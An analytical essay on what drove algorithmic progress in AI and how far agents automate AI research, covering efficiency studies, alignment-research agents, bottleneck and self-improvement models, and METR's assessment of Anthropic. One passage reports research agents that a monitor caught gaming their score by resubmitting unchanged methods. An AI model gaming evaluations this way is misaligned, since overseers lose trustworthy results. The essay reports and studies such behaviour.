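Researchers often measure progress in training methods by how much less computing a new method needs to reach the same performance. A method that needs a tenth as much gives a gain of 10×. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models gained about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

To find which changes drove algorithmic progress, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models, swapped out one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing the model then needed. Most improvements cut the computing needed by less than a factor of 2. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements overlapped.

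This is a tiny part of the 22,000×, but the gain from transformers grew as Gundlach and colleagues used more compute. The part of the loss that training can remove falls roughly as a power of compute, and it fell faster for transformers than for LSTMs.

Suppose, for example, that two designs start out equal. With *C* times as much computing, the old design's loss is multiplied by *C*^(−0.08) and the new one's by *C*^(−0.10). To match the new design, the old one needs *C*^(0.10/0.08) = *C*^1.25 times the starting amount, which is *C*^0.25 times as much as the new design uses. That ratio is 10 when *C* is 10,000 and 100 when *C* is 100 million, so the new design's advantage keeps growing as computing increases, even without further ideas.

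In the experiments, the transformer's advantage was 7.9× at one level of performance and 29× at a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the computing that notable models used in 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| The other changes they counted | 2.6× | 12% |

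The gains multiply to roughly 3,360×, so the shares compare their logarithms.

The second row is about how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any budget increase on a larger model. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their finding required careful, large-scale measurement but no new concept. The transformer is therefore the only item in the table that looks like a large idea, and it accounts for most of the gain.

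The main weakness of this estimate is that it extrapolates from small experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 calculations, about five orders of magnitude below the scale to which the conclusions apply. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% either way, the two largest changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the multipliers themselves could be quite inaccurate. The researchers also didn't test any improvements in data.

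In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the effects of better data and better model recipes. They chose one published recipe and one public dataset to represent each year, and trained small models on combinations of them. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The newer datasets started from much larger collections of web pages, and their makers used classifiers to select the pages that would help a model most.

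This looks much more like a long series of engineering improvements. However, the 2019 recipe was GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the comparison starts after the largest change in the table. Patel and Han also suspect that selecting data carefully matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. And they think many changes to the models mattered mainly because they made huge training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable, a benefit that experiments on small models can't measure.

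The two studies are compatible if a large idea came first and years of smaller improvements followed. Neither covers reinforcement learning, which probably contributed a great deal to the discoveries of 2026. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to models that reason before answering helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that AI rarely advances through "eureka!" moments. It counts the transformer as one, but says that such ideas come years apart and that researchers mostly spend the time between them scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expected another age of research from 2026. If he is right, Anthropic's description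 will fit the next few years less well than it fits the past few.

### What agents do inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) classifies the text that coding agents produce for its researchers by type of work. In January 2026, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every type of work had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the text.

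We can't infer from this how much agents influence planning, because deciding to abandon a project takes one sentence, while building it may take thousands of lines of code. But OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. An Anthropic employee similarly said that "humans have ideas, and the models are able to implement, test and evaluate them" about ten times faster.

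By its own measurements, OpenAI now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It still needs a lot of supervision. People intervened at least once in over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't report how many of these interventions were small corrections and how many kept the task from failing.

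OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any earlier month since the records began in January 2025. The company's computing power grew significantly over the same period, so the agents alone don't explain the increase.

Anthropic's figures, which are also self-reported, come closer to separating engineering from judgment. The company gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

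Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Real training code leaves much less room for improvement, and AlphaEvolve's faster matrix program cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. The speedups are still useful for comparing models, since all the models started from the same code.

To test models' judgment, Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unproductive detour. Models read the session up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of five months earlier.

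This result is less impressive than it sounds, because Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly. In another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model with win rates of 64% and 20% in these two situations would beat the researchers overall only if they chose badly more than about two thirds of the time. The improvement between models is evidence of progress, but Anthropic says large gaps remain in choosing goals.

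### Ten problems that came with a score

In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on research where benchmarks could measure success. They asked the agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy).

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It then posted the result for the other agents to build on. The agents weren't allowed to copy good behavior from a stronger model.

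The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. They took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, although its ordinary average would be 53%. This made it hard for agents to succeed by exploiting one benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

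The agents made progress on all ten problems but did not eliminate them. In two comparisons on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed about 23% and 29% of the gap. The agents' top methods also beat the untrained model on ten benchmarks the agents had never seen, one for each problem.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had up to eight hours to write an idea, and the team trained models using these ideas. They submitted ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

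The comparison was unfair to the researchers, who couldn't test or revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods get scores with random errors, the highest score will typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their results suggest that many cheap trials can beat an expert's first guess, but they don't show that the agents had better ideas. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

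The agents didn't need much originality to do this. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a published approach. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as those that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues required novel methods in two further runs, and a model rated the winning ones as more novel than the human ideas. In separate conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

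A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from a cheating attempt.

An earlier Anthropic experiment gives another reason for caution. Agents and two human researchers tried to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, while the agents closed 97%. But Anthropic reported that the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

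### Two questions that did not

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two AI papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet public. One question was whether developers can break a model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model for tables of data has become inaccurate on new data. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

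Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for using the model and a separate budget for experiments. It completed all the engineering without human help, except that the team had to fix a fault in the scaffold. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines. Before the study, nine of the 11 collaborators who gave a prediction expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

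The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too quickly. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no approach of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

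Model-written reviews pointed out many of the same weaknesses while the agents were still working. Both agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again with a new approach. Both used less than half of their budget for the model. A human researcher with that much money left and a paper that every serious reviewer disliked would probably have tried something else.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew AI had written what they were reviewing. Members of the core team also say they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and one of them had co-written one of the original papers. However, Kirgis and colleagues published most of the material, and when they repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold, they saw nearly all the same failures. This time the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and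 had little left to test its best idea properly.

Stronger models have come out since. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than experts did, but it received a score after each experiment. It is unclear whether newer models would do much better on questions like those Kirgis and colleagues used.

### Whether cheap trials can replace large ideas

The difference between discovery and engineering in AI research is whether the researcher has to decide how to judge the work, not whether the work involves having ideas or writing code. Chen's agents proposed training methods, which most people would call research, but they succeeded because someone had already decided what to measure. Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer and when a failed experiment was a reason to drop an idea.

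People can turn some discovery into engineering by building a benchmark. Sycophancy was once a vague complaint about chatbots, and now an agent can spend two days lowering a model's sycophancy score. But someone first has to notice the problem and find a measure that reflects it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research is too hard to supervise for this to work reliably, so agents could produce convincing results with errors that neither they nor people notice.

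Where a good measure exists, trials that take little compute can probably replace a lot of human work. Ryan Greenblatt noted that many improvements in training data can be found this way, since an agent can train a small model on each version of a dataset and keep the best version. If the estimate of a 12× gain from data is roughly right, such work has helped a great deal. The gains may not continue at the same rate, because Patel and Han mostly compared better ways to select from the same finite stock of web pages.

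It is harder to say whether experiments that use little compute could have led to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues saw its growing advantage in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, tiny by current standards. So once someone had proposed the transformer, a few small experiments at different model sizes could have shown that it was promising. But agents that mostly vary published methods might take a very long time to propose a design so different from earlier ones.

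Small experiments can also mislead. Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's scaling rule partly to the small size of his models. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some ideas might even make small models worse and large ones better. Finding such ideas requires large trials. A run with 10^22 calculations uses as much computing as 100,000 runs with 10^17, so a company can do very few large ones, and choosing the right ones matters much more.

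Cheap trials can therefore produce much of the progress between large ideas, but there is no good evidence yet that they can produce the large ideas themselves. Kirgis and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies requires open-ended research. It isn't surprising that agents haven't produced another transformer, because Gundlach and colleagues found only one change in model design that valuable in the 11 years they studied, and agents have been doing research for far less time.

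## What this means for forecasts of automated AI research

Anyone who forecasts AI progress has to decide how much a few missing skills would hold back agents that can do everything else. There is a standard formula for this. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Suppose a research project takes ten months, eight for engineering and two for deciding what to try. If agents finish the engineering instantly, the project still takes two months, so it is only five times faster. Any further speedup has to come from shortening those two months.

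| Share of the work that speeds up | Speedup if that share is 5 times faster | If it is 20 times faster | If it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 10 | 20 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 17 | 100 |

People who agree that agents will soon do most AI research can therefore still disagree widely about how much faster research will go. If the agents' share takes no time, research goes 5 times faster when they do 80% of the work and 100 times faster when they do 99%.

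The formula can be too pessimistic, because faster engineering may replace some of the slow part. Suppose a researcher with good taste finds a working method after ten trials, while an agent with poor taste needs 100. If the agent runs each trial 20 times faster, it finishes in half the researcher's time, even though its taste hasn't improved. This works only if the trials take little computing power, since the agent runs ten times as many.

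The formula can also be too optimistic. Faster engineering may give people more results to read and more decisions to make, which would lengthen the slow part.

### Coding first, taste later

AI 2027 is a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others published in April 2025. Kokotajlo told Patel that in the first half of 2027, the scenario has automated coders that are excellent but still lack research taste and perhaps organizational skills. These coders do routine work so quickly that the company in the scenario closes the gaps faster than it otherwise would, and by the middle of the year AI does all of the research. Kokotajlo's group later built a model to replace the scenario's forecasts, and it also has coding automated before research taste.

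Kokotajlo guessed that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve about 5 times as fast, and that a superhuman AI researcher would raise this to about 25 times. He said he wasn't very confident in the first number. Most of the speedup in this forecast therefore comes after AI surpasses humans at coding, so someone who doubts that AI will soon develop good research taste should expect a speedup much closer to 5 times than to 25.

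Even the fivefold speedup applies only to algorithms. Kokotajlo thought AI as a whole would progress about 2.5 times as fast, because the supply of chips would grow at its usual speed. Better algorithms help even if nobody adds chips, so the two contributions add up and the bottleneck formula doesn't apply. His figures imply that algorithms normally account for about three eighths of progress (5 × 3/8 + 1 × 5/8 = 2.5). With the same shares, the bottleneck formula would give a speedup of only about 1.4 times.

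Kokotajlo used "taste" fairly narrowly, to mean learning from experiments and running the right ones, so as not to waste computing power. That doesn't obviously include inventing a concept like Galois's. By autumn 2026, models had become good at choosing experiments, at least when they received a quick score. So their difficulty in posing new questions, the weakness most visible in mathematics, may matter less to this forecast than it first seems.

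### Not enough chips

Patel objected in the same conversation that AI companies don't behave as if they were short of researchers. His friends at the companies said only 20 to 30 people on a core pretraining team were finding the algorithmic breakthroughs. He asked why, if more people would help a lot, Google didn't move its smartest employees onto the problem or OpenAI didn't hire every mathematics PhD from Harvard. He suspected that computing power was the real limit, in which case a million AI researchers would mostly wait for chips.

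Kokotajlo accepted much of this. His group had assumed that extra researchers working in parallel would soon add very little. They also expected the agents to think up to 90 times faster than people, and thought further speed would hardly help by then. That left better taste and more computing power as ways to speed up research, and a researcher with better taste gets more out of the same chips.

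The objection is stronger if testing an idea takes a lot of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and experiments used the rest. It also cites an inconclusive attempt to measure how easily research labor can replace experimental computing. How easily it can do so determines how much a company gains from agents that think of ideas faster than it can test them.

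Chips might limit progress in another way. Some methods help only large models, as the growing advantage of transformers suggests. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model's capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing used for training. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing, because the company lacks the computing to take advantage of it. Raising *T* to 1,000 as well brings capability to a million.

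The real relationship is probably less strict than this. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected to have more chips every year. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips might look for different methods.

### Whether the speedup feeds itself

In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could trigger an "intelligence explosion", according to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026). AI could help with research without causing such an explosion, which requires each improvement to speed up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

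Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether this is already happening. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their model, progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better algorithms) > 1

They estimate the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year, and the third at 6.5 points for each increase in efficiency by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). The middle number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

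For example, making algorithms ten times as efficient would add about 15 points, but it would also make further improvement ten times as hard, so research effort would have to rise tenfold to keep progress at the same rate. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points, or 9% per point, compounded. At this rate, 15 points would raise research effort only 3.7-fold, and progress would slow unless the company added people or chips.

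Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising.

The conclusion also depends on the growth rate they chose for algorithms. They list another estimate of tenfold improvement per year. With that rate and the same growth in inputs, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below 9%. But research inputs may also have grown much faster lately. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. So I would be guessing, as they partly were, about which side of the threshold the companies are on.

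They also describe how a real acceleration could stop. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the cost of that one to zero, the total only halves. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with new model designs. They call the resulting burst of progress a "growth spurt".

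The futurist Ramez Naam is more skeptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply less than 2 times. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's records of real research tasks. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that their success rate falls to 80% for tasks of about 15 minutes. AI 2027 had implied that models would achieve that rate on tasks about 44 times as long, or about 11 hours, by July 2026.

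This is a useful warning against relying on benchmarks, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because it counts every task in which a person intervened as a failure, even if the person typed one sentence and saved the agent an hour. Naam himself says the tasks are not directly comparable. He also reports that the forecasters behind AI 2027 still expect roughly the future it described and think events are following it more closely than they had expected.

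In October, Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* added that running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner but helps less as problems get harder. Naam left open whether large groups of agents could produce conceptual breakthroughs.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published better evidence on November 5 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).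 When they included other developers' models in the analysis, their estimate of the speedup fell to 1.4 times.

Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The company could still be only twice as fast overall, because the bottleneck formula gives a speedup of 2 if about 55% of the work became 12 times faster and the rest didn't change. But the 12 comes from informal polls and interviews, and people often overestimate how much AI helps them, so the share of work that sped up could be larger than 55%.

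The same employees had reported half that gain a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a doubling would pass the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration if the new model were less than about 4.5 points ahead of the old one. I wouldn't put much weight on this either, because labor is only one input to research, so doubling its productivity has less effect than doubling research effort.

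METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. This finding matters most for the dispute over taste and chips, but outsiders can't check it. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speedup could help others go faster. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

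If METR is right, Anthropic doubled its speed while people still supplied those contributions. Engineering help evidently made more difference than many forecasters had thought. Thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But a doubling doesn't mean that the process has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that progress can be rapid without becoming self-amplifying, and can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. For example, if each improvement leads to 0.6 of another, the total levels off at 2.5 times the original improvement.

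### Whether mathematics is a preview

By Patel's argument of April 2025, the missing discoveries suggest that models lack general intelligence, but also that they will gain enormously from their knowledge once they become generally intelligent. A worse record in 2025 was therefore a reason to expect a larger jump later.

Mathematics in 2026 looks a lot like this. Within months, models went from solving almost none of the remaining Erdős problems to producing OpenAI's 372 claimed results, often with knowledge that had been available for some time. Their knowledge of mathematics became much more useful once they were skilled enough at long mathematical arguments, and they didn't need to acquire general intelligence first. Their knowledge of medicine has not yet proved as useful. I think the inference is right for one field at a time, so it is important to know whether AI research is next.

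Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI will change AI development as it has changed mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so they value a new concept more than a long list of solved problems. Solving well-defined problems is worth more to AI companies, which mostly want methods that work. He thinks much of AI research consists of persistence and connecting ideas from neighboring fields, which models are already good at.

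Patel's example is the transformer. Researchers had identified attention, its central mechanism, before the 2017 transformer paper, and his friend Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. This makes it less likely that large ideas in AI require rare genius. But Douglas is judging with hindsight, and an agent working in 2015 would have had to pick attention from the many ideas available then.

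Patel also addresses the objection that models can't pose powerful questions. He points out that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a weak example, because the result concerns the forced version of Navier–Stokes and people dispute whose ideas it used. The unit distance proof would have been a better one.

The bigger problem for Patel's analogy is that AI research results are often harder to check than proofs. Lean can check a finished proof without a new experiment, and a correct proof stays correct. A training method may work only in small models or overlap with another method, so a company with 372 improvements can't simply multiply their gains. Some AI research is as easy to check as a proof, since a computer can easily test whether a program gives the same output in less time. But testing a new model design properly can require a large training run, and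 no benchmark fully measures whether a model has good judgment.

The success in mathematics is good evidence that agents will find many improvements in the easily checked parts of AI research. It is weaker evidence about the rest, although METR's result suggests that the easily checked parts make up a substantial share.

Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. Thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year off. Both forecasts depend on the acceleration continuing through the parts of model training that people still do.

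Automating AI research wouldn't by itself supply good training for other work, so Patel's forecast for every field depends on more than that automation. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His remaining technical doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as fundamental discoveries like CRISPR, though he was almost certain that models would eventually be able to do them.

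In an earlier conversation with Barnett, when both were researchers at Epoch AI, Ege Erdil argued that mathematics is one input to a process with perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks, so automating it alone would achieve little. He expected AI to take about 30 years to become able to do any job that people could do remotely. He admitted he had already been too pessimistic about mathematics, which is a reason to doubt his timeline. But faster progress in mathematics doesn't refute his argument, because he never expected mathematics to be the main obstacle.

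Patel made a similar point in 2025, when he suggested that models might need data they could get only by working in the real world. Kokotajlo replied that most of the relevant evidence for AI research is inside the data centers. That answer is good for AI research but less convincing for medicine, where trials are slow.
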